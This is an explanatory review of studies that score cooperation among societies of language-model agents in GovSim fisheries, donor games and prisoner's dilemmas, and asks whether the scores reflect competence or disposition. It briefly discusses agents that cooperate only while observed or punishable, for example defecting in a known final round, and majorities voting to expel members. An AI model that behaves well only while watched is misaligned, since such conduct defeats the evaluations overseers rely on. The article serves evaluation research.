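# General capability and cooperation scores in societies of language-model agents

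## Social dilemmas, agent societies and the claim that stronger models cooperate more

A language model is a program, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude, that responds to text with text. Researchers test whether such programs can cooperate by having several copies of one share a simulated lake, exchange favours or pay into a common fund. Each copy gains by taking more for itself, but the whole group loses if every copy does so. The researchers then score how well the group did, and in some of these tests only the strongest models have succeeded at all. Their higher scores could mean that more capable models are more willing to cooperate, or that they are better at the planning, arithmetic and negotiation that even a willing agent would need.

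### Social dilemmas

*Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defines a social dilemma as a situation in which each individual gets more by defecting (the usual word for making the selfish choice) than by cooperating, whatever the others do, yet everyone gets more if all cooperate than if all defect. One of the article's examples is a request that households keep their thermostats low to save fuel. A single household that complies is cold and saves almost no fuel, but if every household keeps the heating high, the fuel may run out and all may freeze.

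The smallest case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once without knowing the other's choice. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor promises each of two bank robbers freedom for confessing if the other stays silent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to get language models to cooperate, uses the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is player A's payoff and the second is player B's.

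| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two players, A and B, each start with 1 unit, and cooperating means giving up that unit so that the other player gets 2. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore gets one unit more by defecting in either case, and the same holds for B, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. The same dilemma arises with any payoffs for which defecting alone earns a player more than joint cooperation, joint cooperation more than joint defection, and joint defection more than cooperating alone.

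With more players, the dilemma often concerns a shared resource, or commons. The classic example is Garrett Hardin's pasture, which is open to every herdsman. Dawes supplied figures for it. Suppose ten herdsmen each keep one bull on the pasture, which can feed ten bulls to 1,000 pounds each but eleven only to 900. A herdsman who adds a second bull then owns 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, but the other nine herdsmen lose 100 pounds each, and the total falls from 10,000 pounds to 9,900.

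In a public goods game, players decide how much to give instead of how much to take. The payoffs in Tewolde and colleagues' three-player version are the same as if each player starts with one unit and can put it into a fund, which grows by half and is then split equally among all three, regardless of who contributed. Each unit contributed returns only half a unit to the player who gave it. If all three contribute, each finishes with 1.5 units. If nobody does, each keeps 1. If only one player holds back, that player finishes with 2 and the other two with 1 each.

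Suppose the prisoner's dilemma above is repeated, with a chance *δ* of another round after each one, and each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Steady cooperation earns 2 a round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − *δ*). A player who defects at the start gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *δ* is one half or more. Even a player with no concern for the partner will therefore cooperate if the game is likely enough to continue.

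The calculation fails if both players know which round is the last. A selfish player defects in that round because there is no later cooperation to protect. Both players can foresee this, so they have no selfish reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

Reputation can sustain cooperation even when the same players don't meet repeatedly. Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because a reputation for helping brings help from others later. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied it with the donor game, in which one player can give up an amount *c* so that another receives a larger amount *b*. If donors help only recipients with a good record, players who never give cannot prosper as long as *qb* > *c*, where *q*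 is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record. In the paper's experiment *b* was twice *c*, so *q* had to exceed one half.

Repetition and reputation thus weaken the first of Dawes's conditions. A player still scores more by defecting in any single round, but may not over the whole game. Most tests of agent societies use repeated games, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting their results.

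### Agent societies and their scores

An agent society is a group of language-model agents that interact repeatedly. In most studies every agent runs on the same model, so a "GPT-4o society" is several copies of GPT-4o with separate memories. The researchers write a scaffold, a program around the model that stores each agent's memory, states the rules and carries out the agent's decisions. Other studies mix models. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, matched each of their six models with every other.

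A language model plays a game by answering a prompt. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), a preprint on 25 models and 38 games, gives an example from the seventh round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt lists the payoffs and the moves so far, under the neutral labels "Option J" and "Option F", and asks for a choice. The opponent has cooperated four times and then defected twice. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated again, while GPT-5 Nano defected.

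In other games, agents choose a quantity or write a message. In the fishing simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), each agent privately states how much it wants to catch that month. The program then reveals all the catches, and the agents discuss them in ordinary language before the next month begins.

The tests give agents different instructions, which affects what the results can show. Piatti and colleagues worded theirs to avoid priming agents for either cooperation or greed. In the donor game, Vallinder and Hughes told each agent that its goal was to finish with as many units as possible. An agent that keeps everything in that game may just be following its prompt, so its selfishness is hard to attribute to the model.

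A cooperation score is the number a test uses to measure cooperation. In a commons game it may be the share of runs in which the resource lasts to the final month, in a donor game the resources the agents hold at the end, and in a prisoner's dilemma the proportion of cooperative moves. The proportion of cooperative moves records the agents' choices, but survival and final resources are outcomes that also depend on other factors, such as whether the agents could add up their catches. Piatti and colleagues held that no single number could track the whole state of a game like theirs, and reported efficiency, equality and overuse alongside survival.

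General capability, the other quantity in the claim, is what a model's results on many unrelated tests of knowledge and reasoning have in common.

### Task competence and cooperative disposition

Task competence is skill at the planning, arithmetic and negotiation needed to reach the cooperative outcome in a given test. Cooperative disposition is an agent's tendency to choose the jointly beneficial action when it understands the situation and could do otherwise.

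Two households with thermostats illustrate the difference between a disposition to cooperate and the competence to do it. The first sincerely wants to save fuel but misreads the controls and heats empty rooms all night. The second can programme the system precisely, but it keeps the heating low only while the utility company reads the meter and turns it up in the week the meter breaks. Someone who saw only the fuel bills from the weeks when the meter worked would judge the second household more cooperative, even though only the first wants to save fuel.

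The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, draws a similar distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do. It also separates cooperativeness from pure altruism, since an agent that cooperates with everyone is easy to exploit. An agent that stops helping a known cheat may therefore still be disposed to cooperate. Dawes supposed that people cooperate when they understand the dilemma and have some reason to believe that the others will not defect. If so, even a player disposed to cooperate may hold back among strangers.

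Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) give a more exact account in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*. They compare such properties to the fragility of a wine glass, which would break if struck, even if nothing ever strikes it. They write *p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*) for the probability of a behaviour *v*, given features *π* of the situation and properties *θ* of the system. A capability shows in how that probability changes as the task gets harder, while a propensity, their word for what is called a disposition here, shows in how it changes with the incentives.

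To measure agents' disposition to cooperate, an experimenter should keep the task equally hard and vary the incentive to cooperate, as with the broken meter; to measure their competence, the experimenter should keep the incentives fixed and vary the difficulty. A single survival rate, taken at one level of difficulty and under one set of incentives, measures neither disposition nor competence.

### The argument and its rival

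Set out in steps, the case for the cooperativeness of strong models runs as follows.

1. Cooperation scores rise with general capability.
2. Cooperation scores measure cooperative disposition.
3. So more capable models are more disposed to cooperate.

Piatti and colleagues prompted the claim that stronger models cooperate more when they found in 2024 that all but the most powerful models exhausted a shared resource, while the best sustained it in just under 54% of runs. But *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of public goods games, found less cooperation in models built for extended reasoning. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.16) between capability and group performance across eight models. That sample is small, and the test was not a social dilemma because agents lost nothing by helping. Even so, these later results mean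 we can no longer assume that cooperation generally rises with capability.

Even where scores rise with capability, it takes a further argument to show that more capable models are more inclined to cooperate. The scores may instead measure task competence, in which case they show at most that more capable models are better at bringing about cooperative outcomes in these games, a much less surprising result. This reading is close to the diagnosis of Piatti and colleagues, who traced most of the failures to models that could not work out the long-term effects of their actions on the group. They also noted that even a purely selfish agent has to limit its harvest if it wants a large total over many months. A surviving fish stock is therefore good evidence that the agents could plan and agree, but it does not show what their motives were.

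Running more models through the same test will not settle the matter, because both readings predict that scores will rise with capability. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli argues that in complex cooperation scenarios it becomes hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. She also warns that a model too weak to pursue its own interest may appear cooperative, so its mistakes may be falsely reassuring. The two readings are also compatible, since a score may depend on both competence and disposition, in proportions that differ from game to game.

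The difference between the ability to cooperate and the disposition to do so matters most when cooperation no longer benefits the agent. An agent with only the ability will cooperate as long as its partners can reward or punish it, but may stop in a known last round, when nobody keeps a record, or when the other side is too weak to retaliate. Greater capability would help such an agent notice these opportunities sooner. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI (2020)* also warns that some cooperative capabilities are close to coercive ones and can be used to exclude others.

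Current models already differ in how they act in the last round, when defection can no longer be punished. In Affonso's ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. A score averaged over all ten rounds would hide most of that contrast. Affonso leans towards attributing Claude's cooperation to its disposition and Gemini's to calculation, but concedes that the Claude models may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction to such choices. If so, part of Claude's apparent goodwill in the last round is due to its not having reasoned this way.

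## The survival score in commons simulations

The 2024 result that prompted the claim about stronger models comes from Piatti and colleagues' Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim), whose main score is the survival rate. Researchers still use GovSim, and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports its original metrics for newer models such as GPT-4.1.

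### The rules of GovSim

In GovSim's fishery, five agents called John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. All five run on the same model, and the lake starts full.

1. Each agent privately states how many tons it wants to catch, from 0 to 100.
2. The program takes the catches out of the lake. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish unit by unit at random until they run out.
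3. A mayor announces what each agent caught, and the agents talk it over in a group chat.
4. Each agent notes anything from the conversation that it needs for its planning.
5. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can catch anything more. Otherwise the run lasts twelve months.

The prompt tells each agent that a ton of fish earns 1,000 dollars and that its goal is to optimise its income over many months. It also gives one worked example of how the fish grow back. The rules don't specify a final month, so the agents can't reason backwards from a last round.

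The group can safely harvest up to the sustainability threshold, the largest total harvest that lets the stock grow back to its present level. If *h* is the stock and *g* is the growth rule, the threshold *f* is the largest *x* for which *g*(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*. Because the fish double, the threshold is half the stock. A full lake can supply 50 tons a month, or 10 for each agent, and a lake of 80 tons can supply 40.

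Suppose four agents take 10 tons each from the full lake and Luke takes 20. The 40 tons left grow to 80. To refill the lake, the group must cut its next harvest to 30 tons, or 6 each. Over the two months Luke catches 26 tons instead of 20, and each of the others catches 16 instead of 20. The game is a social dilemma because Luke gains by overfishing even though he shares in the later cut.

If everyone goes back to catching 10 tons each, the stock falls from 80 to 60 and then to 20, and the agents empty the lake in the fourth month. A quota that is safe when the lake is full is too high once the lake is depleted, so a group that has overfished once has to work out a new limit and agree to it.

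GovSim has two other scenarios with the same numbers. In the pasture scenario, shepherds decide how many flocks to bring to 100 hectares of grass, and each flock eats one hectare. In the pollution scenario, factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1% of a river. The remaining grass or clean water doubles every month, as the fish do.

### From catches to scores

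Survival time is the number of months for which the stock stays above the collapse point. The survival rate is the share of runs in which survival time reaches twelve. Gain is what an agent catches over the whole run, averaged over the five agents in the published results. Efficiency compares the group's total catch with 600 tons, which is what it would get by taking 50 tons in each of the twelve months:

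*efficiency* = 1 − max(0, 600 − *total catch*) / 600

The table applies these definitions to four simple patterns of fishing.

| Pattern | Survival time | Gain per agent | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes 20 tons in the first month | 1 month | 20 | 16.7% |
| Luke takes 20 once, and all other catches are 10 until the fish run out | 4 months | 36 | 30% |
| Everyone takes 5 tons every month | 12 months | 60 | 50% |
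| Everyone takes 10 tons every month | 12 months | 120 | 100% |

The last two groups have the same survival rate, although one catches twice as much as the other. The survival rate measures only whether the agents avoided taking too much, not whether they found the right amount.

Piatti and colleagues based their equality score on the Gini coefficient, a standard index of how unevenly a total is divided. A group can score high on equality and still deplete the fishery. Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, scored a perfect 100 for equality, yet its agents exhausted the fish in the first month of every run.

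### What the 2024 models scored

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three scenarios, or fifteen runs per model. Five of the thirteen models in their main results completed all twelve months in at least one run. The table gives their survival rates.

| Model | All runs | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 100% | 20% | 40% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 60% | 80% | 0% |
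| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The other eight scored zero: GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-72B. All thirteen models are now outdated.

Eight of the thirteen models had a survival rate of zero and lasted less than two months on average. This is a floor effect: so many models score at or near the minimum that the test can't be used to rank them. Llama-3-70B is much more capable than Llama-3-8B, yet both exhausted the resource in the first month of every run, with a gain of 20 and an efficiency of 16.7%. Models below a certain level of capability failed and those above it had mixed results, but the scores contain almost no information about whether cooperation rises with capability within the weaker half of the group.

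The order of the models above the step is uncertain. GPT-4o survived eight of its fifteen runs, Claude 3 Opus seven and GPT-4-turbo six. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's survival time, 7.1 to 11.5 months, overlaps Claude 3 Opus's, 4.0 to 9.8 months. The runs were also not very independent, because Piatti and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. This removed much of the usual variation between runs.

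The scenario affects survival about as much as the model does. Claude 3 Opus sustained the pasture in four runs out of five, but in the pollution scenario it used up the clean water in the first month every time. GPT-4-turbo sustained the fishery in every run but the pasture in none of its five. The arithmetic is the same in all three scenarios, so neither a fixed willingness to hold back nor a fixed skill at arithmetic explains these differences by itself. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents need to think about only one quantity, the fish, whereas the other scenarios link two, such as sheep and grass. If so, the score partly measures how well a model translates a story into numbers.

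The fishery also has a ceiling effect, with several models reaching the top survival score. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both survived every run, so their survival scores are equal, but GPT-4-turbo's agents caught an average of 108.8 tons each, close to the maximum of 120, while GPT-4o's caught only 71.4. GPT-4o's agents sustained the fish population partly by catching far less than the lake could supply.

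Over-usage, another of GovSim's metrics, ranks the models quite differently. It is meant to give the percentage of catches that exceed the sustainability threshold, so lower is better. Llama-3-8B never got past the first month but scored 20.0%, better than the 47.0% of Qwen-110B, which survived three runs. This is partly because over-usage counts excessive catches but ignores their size. A group that destroys the resource at once also has only one month in which to make excessive catches.

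The printed formula for over-usage compares each agent's own catch with the threshold for the whole group. Five agents who each take 20 tons from a full lake would have an over-usage of zero, because none exceeded the 50-ton threshold, even though together they emptied the lake. The published figures can't have come from this formula alone. Claude 3 Haiku's groups all collapsed in the first month, and with five agents and one month the formula can yield only multiples of 20%, but the reported figure is 35.7% in every run. Survival time and gain are easier to check and therefore more trustworthy.

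### Reproductions with newer models

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery simulation with eight of the original models, running each three times. Each model passed or failed as it had in the original study. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o survived all twelve months in every run, while GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and four Llama models lasted one or two months. The researchers also tested four models that Piatti and colleagues had not. The open model DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fish stock in every run and caught 119.4 tons per agent. GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen models failed in every run.

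The reproduction did not match the original over-usage figures as closely. Llama-3-70B scored about 39% in the original fishery and 100% in the reproduction. GPT-4o-mini also scored 100%, in groups where each agent had taken exactly 20 tons. That score would fit a comparison of each agent's catch with its own share of 10 tons, which suggests that the two studies computed the metric differently.

Curvo and colleagues found that failing groups typically took more than 70% of the fish in the first month, whereas groups that began by taking less than half survived. The agents make that first catch before they talk to each other. For most of the models with a survival rate of zero, the score therefore reflects five separate decisions about how much to catch. The lake was empty or nearly empty by the time the agents could talk, so these groups did not fail because they broke an agreement or could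 not reach one.

Conversation can lead agents in a mixed group to limit their catch if the fish last long enough. In one group, four DeepSeek-V3 agents began by taking 10 tons each, and one GPT-4o-mini agent took 20. A DeepSeek agent then proposed a limit of 10 tons for everyone, and the GPT-4o-mini agent agreed. Groups with this mix survived all twelve months in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek agents, only one run in three survived, and with three GPT-4o-mini agents none did.

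DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo both have a perfect survival rate when each plays among its own copies. But when Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent among four GPT-4-turbo agents, the lake's fish stock lasted less than four months on average. The survival rate doesn't capture a large difference in how well the two models' groups cope with a member who starts out by overfishing, although three runs per group is weak evidence.

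Curvo and colleagues also adapted the fishery into a game in which agents share a house and must each spend effort removing rubbish before it makes the house unliveable. Eight of the eleven models they tried kept the house liveable in every run, the highest possible survival score. These included Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, which had all failed the fishery.

The reproduction attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain, and notes that the agents talked about taking turns, as people do with household chores. Another possible explanation is that a model tends to name large numbers in both games, which is harmful in the fishery but helpful in the house. Such a model would fail in the fishery and pass in the house without being any more cooperative in the house. Under either explanation, a zero in the fishery does not mean that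 a model's agents are unable to look after something they share.

In a second reproduction, *Reproducibility Study*, Silverio et al. (2026) dispute the original claim about which models succeed. They ran GovSim with recent small open models and found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B sustained the resource. This model has 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and its makers trained it on reasoning written out by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. In 2024, Llama-3-70B, which has five times as many parameters, never survived the first month.

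So the largest models are no longer the only ones that succeed. The result is weaker evidence against the claim that only the most capable models succeed, since a small model trained on good reasoning can be more capable than a large older one. Silverio et al. attribute the change to better model design and instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Model size indicated capability fairly well among the models of 2024, but poorly by 2026.

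### GovSim-SelfGovern

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) rebuilt the fishery for a newer generation of models under the name GovSim-SelfGovern. Five agents again fish for twelve rounds, and the remaining fish double after each. But every agent now needs seven tons a round to survive. An agent that catches less must make up the shortfall from its savings, and if it can't, it leaves the game for good.

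In half of the main runs, the agents can also make laws. A law is a short program that can cap catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. The simulation tests each proposed law on a copy of the current state and shows the agents what would happen. They then vote, and a law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round. In the other half, the agents can talk but not make laws, as in the original GovSim.

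The study has three kinds of lake. Under abundance, the lake keeps its capacity of 100 tons and can supply 50 tons a round, well above the 35 that five agents need. In the second kind, capacity shrinks to 65 tons and the supply eventually falls to 32.5 tons a round, so the agents can get by only if they save early. Under what Rehm calls fatal scarcity, capacity shrinks to 56 tons and the supply to 28 tons a round, which isn't enough for five agents.

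Rehm reports two survival scores. The first is the share of runs that last twelve rounds with at least one agent left, which is closer to the old survival rate. The second, intact-community survival, also requires that no agent starved. The table shows both scores under abundance, and each figure is based on five runs.

| Model | No laws: at least one agent left | No laws: nobody starved | With laws: nobody starved |
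|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With laws, five of the eight models, including some small ones, reach 100% survival. Without laws, which is the fairer comparison with 2024, only GPT-5.4 Mini reaches 100% on the stricter score. Averaged over all eight models, laws raised intact survival from 52.5% to 75%, but the improvement is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for making six such comparisons (*p* = 0.21).

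Newer models can still fail to preserve the lake. Without laws, groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which was released in late 2025, ran it down in fewer than three rounds on average. The larger model of a pair does not always do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini beat Nano, but the two Qwen models tied on the stricter score, and Mistral Small 4 beat Mistral Large 3. The study leaves the top of the capability range untested because it does not include OpenAI's or Anthropic's most capable models.

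The survival of the resource can be a misleading measure, as the results for Mistral Large 3 show. Without laws, its agents never took more than the lake could replace, and fish remained at the end of every run, which is a perfect score by the 2024 standard. But the group caught less than 60% of what the lake could have supplied and shared it unevenly, so most of the agents starved. On average, fewer than two of the five were still in the game after twelve rounds.

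GPT-5.4 Mini's perfect score also has a simple explanation. Its efficiency under abundance was exactly 70% in every run, with no inequality. Seven tons for each of five agents makes 35, which is 70% of 50, so each agent was evidently taking only the seven tons it needed to live. This works very well in a lake that can replace 50 tons a round, but fails in one that can replace only 32.5 or 28. In the two shrinking lakes without laws, no GPT-5.4 Mini community stayed intact. Every run ended in the eighth round in the first lake and in the seventh in the second.

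By this point, the over-usage measure was no longer useful. Rehm reads it as comparing one agent's catch with the whole group's threshold, and found that it never exceeded 1.08% in the new runs. The excessive catches by single agents seen in 2024 had almost disappeared, but groups still overfished because their modest individual catches added up to too much. Rehm therefore counted the rounds in which the total catch exceeded half the lake's capacity. Without laws, this happened in about a fifth of rounds under abundance and in more than half under fatal scarcity.

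Without laws, intact survival was 5% in the lake that shrank to 65 tons and zero for all eight models under fatal scarcity. The same models had ranged from 0% to 100% under abundance. Survival rates depend on the size of the lake at least as much as on the agents, so comparing models is of little use unless the lake is hard enough for some to fail and easy enough for others to succeed.

### What counts as survival under fatal scarcity

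With laws, one of forty runs under fatal scarcity (2.5%) ended without starvation. Rehm then switched on extended reasoning, in which a model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and eleven of forty runs (27.5%) ended without starvation. If survival is treated as a cooperation score, this looks like strong evidence that better reasoning makes agents more cooperative.

All eleven successes involved expelling members. The score's name is misleading here, because an agent that the others vote out does not count as having starved, and a community can be "intact" without it. Expulsion is appealing because four agents need 28 tons a round, exactly what the shrunken lake supplies, so a group that acts early enough has to remove only one. The groups using extended reasoning that reached the twelfth round had, on average, just over two of their five members left.

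The only success without extended reasoning involved an even more drastic measure, a law that expelled four of the five agents. One of those four proposed it, and three of them voted for it.

Rehm reached the same 27.5% survival rate in another forty runs, in which the agents had no extended reasoning but started with a common treasury of 100 units that they could share out by law. Five agents fall short by seven tons a round in the shrunken lake, so the treasury could cover the gap for about fourteen rounds. Eleven of these runs also succeeded, and in ten of them all five agents were still there at the end. The same survival rate therefore describes both a society that fed its members and one that got rid of some of them.

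Extended reasoning didn't help every model. GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in three runs out of five, and neither Mistral model succeeded in any. Qwen 3.5 Flash got much worse, and its runs lasted 2.8 rounds on average instead of 10.4. Rehm remarks that the overall gain goes against reports, including *Corrupted by Reasoning*, that stronger reasoning lowers cooperation. The findings may not conflict. Reasoning helped these agents notice that the lake could not feed five and pass laws accordingly, but it is at best debatable whether a majority that expels a minority is cooperating.

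Rehm also tested the agents' willingness to make sacrifices more directly, by holding one expulsion law fixed and changing the circumstances of the vote. With nothing added to the prompt, agents voted for their own removal 4% of the time under abundance and 34% under fatal scarcity, where it could do some good. Under scarcity, a note about duty to the community raised the rate to 91%, and a note telling agents to act in their own interest cut it to 2.5%.

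The votes also depended on how the simulation presented the law. In a related experiment, an expulsion passed 8.3% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be removed immediately, and 54.7% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later round and the ballot named nobody. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they generally understood what the law would do. These votes come closer to measuring disposition than any survival rate does, because they require no fishing, planning or bargaining. Rehm concludes from them that the agents have almost no stable disposition to sacrifice themselves, because a single sentence in the prompt can produce nearly any answer.

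## The resource score in repeated donor games

Agents in the donor game cooperate by giving some of their own resources to a stranger, rather than by taking less from a shared stock as they do in the fishery. In a December 2024 study, Vallinder and Hughes had societies of language-model agents play the game over ten generations and scored each society by how much its agents owned at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better than the other two models, and GPT-4o, which had the highest survival rate in GovSim, came last.

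### How reputation can support giving

Indirect reciprocity depends on a record of who has given. The simplest record is an image score, which rises when a player gives and falls when the player refuses.

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) describes a donor's strategy with two probabilities: that of giving to a recipient with a good reputation and that of giving to one with a bad reputation. Always giving is (1, 1), never giving is (0, 0), and giving only to recipients with a good reputation is (1, 0).

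A group of (1, 0) players can resist (0, 0) players, who soon have bad reputations and receive nothing. It can't resist (1, 1) players in the same way, because the two strategies earn the same while everybody is giving. The (1, 1) players can therefore become more common by chance. Once enough players give regardless of reputation, players who refuse to give do better again. Game theorists call the (1, 1) players second-order free riders, because they leave punishing selfish players to others.

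Under image scoring, a donor also loses reputation for refusing to help a known cheat. Other norms allow justified punishment, so a donor in good standing can refuse a recipient in bad standing and stay in good standing. Vallinder and Hughes cite eight such norms that can keep cooperation stable. To apply one, a donor needs to know whom the recipient refused as well as whether the recipient refused anyone.

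### The rules of the game

1. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, start with 10 units each. Every agent writes a one-sentence strategy before play begins.
2. In each of twelve rounds, the program pairs six donors with six recipients. A donor decides how many units to give up, and the recipient gets twice that number. Donors and recipients then swap roles.
3. From the second round on, the donor sees a trace of up to three earlier gifts. It shows what share of its resources the recipient gave away in the previous round, what share the partner who received that gift had given in the round before, and so on.
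4. After the twelfth round, the six agents with the most resources survive.
5. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and final scores, write their own strategies and join the survivors for the next generation.

The agents can't message each other and don't know how many rounds there will be. They are told in their instructions that the best-performing half will survive.

Vallinder and Hughes write that no agent faces a former partner, which would rule out direct repayment. This can't be strictly true, because twelve rounds would require twelve different partners and there are only eleven other agents. Since everyone alternates between giving and receiving, an agent can meet only the six who started in the other role. At best, the schedule can stop a donor from giving to the same recipient twice. The error probably matters little, because the prompt for each gift doesn't list who gave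 to the donor earlier.

### From gifts to a score

The cooperation score is the average number of units the agents hold after the last round. For each unit a donor gives up, the recipient gets two, so the group gains one. The score therefore equals the 10 starting units plus the average number of units each agent gave away. It measures cooperative acts more directly than GovSim's survival rate does, but it magnifies small differences in giving, because earlier gifts increase the amount agents can give later.

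Suppose every donor always gives the same fraction *d* of its resources. Let *D* be what each donor holds at the start of a round and *R* what each recipient holds. After the round, the recipients become donors and the donors become recipients, so the new holdings are:

*D*′ = *R* + 2*dD*

*R*′ = (1 − *d*)*D*

If *d* is one half, each donor gives 5 of its 10 units in the first round and keeps 5, while each recipient ends up with 20. In the second round, the agents with 20 give away 10 and keep 10, and those with 5 end up with 25. After twelve rounds, half the agents hold about 577 units and the other half about 211, for an average of 394. The table gives the results for other fractions.

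| Share given every time | Average final resources |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 44% | 238 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 54% | 554 |
| 60% | 931 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Raising gifts from 50% to 60% more than doubles the score over twelve rounds, because the difference in growth compounds. The group's wealth soon grows by a factor of about *d* + √(1 − *d* + *d*²) each round, where *d* is the fraction given. This factor is 1.37 for gifts of 50% and 1.47 for gifts of 60%.

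Agents who receive in the last round finish with more resources, whatever their strategy. Vallinder and Hughes therefore ran the game twice in each generation, so that every agent received in the last round once, and selected the survivors by their average score across the two games.

Selection doesn't favour generosity by itself. If one of the twelve agents never gave anything and the others always gave half, regardless of reputation, the free rider could expect to finish with about 490 units, averaged over the two games, and the others with about 216 each. The free rider would easily survive to the next generation. Generous agents can outlast selfish ones only if donors give less to recipients with a poor record.

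A high resource score is evidence of generous giving, but it doesn't show whether donors practise indirect reciprocity or give indiscriminately. A society that gives everything to everyone gets the maximum score of 30,720, even though a single selfish newcomer could take its donations and give nothing back.

### Results for the three models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score rose over the generations, while GPT-4o's fell slightly in all five of its runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash finished between them with no steady trend, and several of its runs improved before cooperation collapsed. The three models ranked in the same order when Vallinder and Hughes changed the multiplier on gifts from 2 to 1.5 or 3.

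Vallinder and Hughes chart the individual runs on scales that reach 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. These limits are only a rough guide to the best scores, but they show how much the measure magnifies differences in giving. Constant gifts of about 81%, 55% and 21% would produce those three totals, so gifts less than four times as large would produce a total 150 times as large.

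Cooperation developed in only three of Claude's five runs. The first generation gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in those runs, and 44% and 47% in the two where cooperation failed to develop. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society that starts below some threshold of generosity is bound to end in mutual defection. Their evidence for a threshold is thin, because even if initial generosity had no effect, the two failures would be the two least generous runs one time in ten.

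In a second experiment, donors could also punish a recipient by spending some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini's agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, and their final resources dropped sharply. GPT-4o's agents punished in 1.65% of encounters, and their score hardly changed. Each unit spent on punishment removes three units from the group's total. Gemini's lower score therefore partly reflects its agents' readiness to give up units to punish others, which can support cooperation in experiments with people.

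More of Claude's runs reached high scores when punishment was available, and Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can make use of punishment. But its agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Five runs of ten generations contain 7,200 encounters if both games in each generation count, so there were about four punishments, too few to explain a large rise in wealth. The threat of punishment may have made the agents more generous, or these five runs may have started better than the first five.

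### Generosity, punishment and biased changes of strategy

Vallinder and Hughes base their three explanations for Claude's lead on the single best run of each model.

**Initial generosity.** Claude's agents may start out more generous, and each large gift then prompts others. In the published examples, Claude's first strategies begin with gifts of 40% and GPT-4o's with about 20%. Of the three explanations, this one comes closest to cooperative disposition, since donors in the first round know nothing about their recipients. But the prompt asks agents to think about what would succeed, so a selfish agent that foresaw how gifts compound might also open generously. Initial generosity is also not enough on its own, because Gemini's best run began almost as generously as Claude's.

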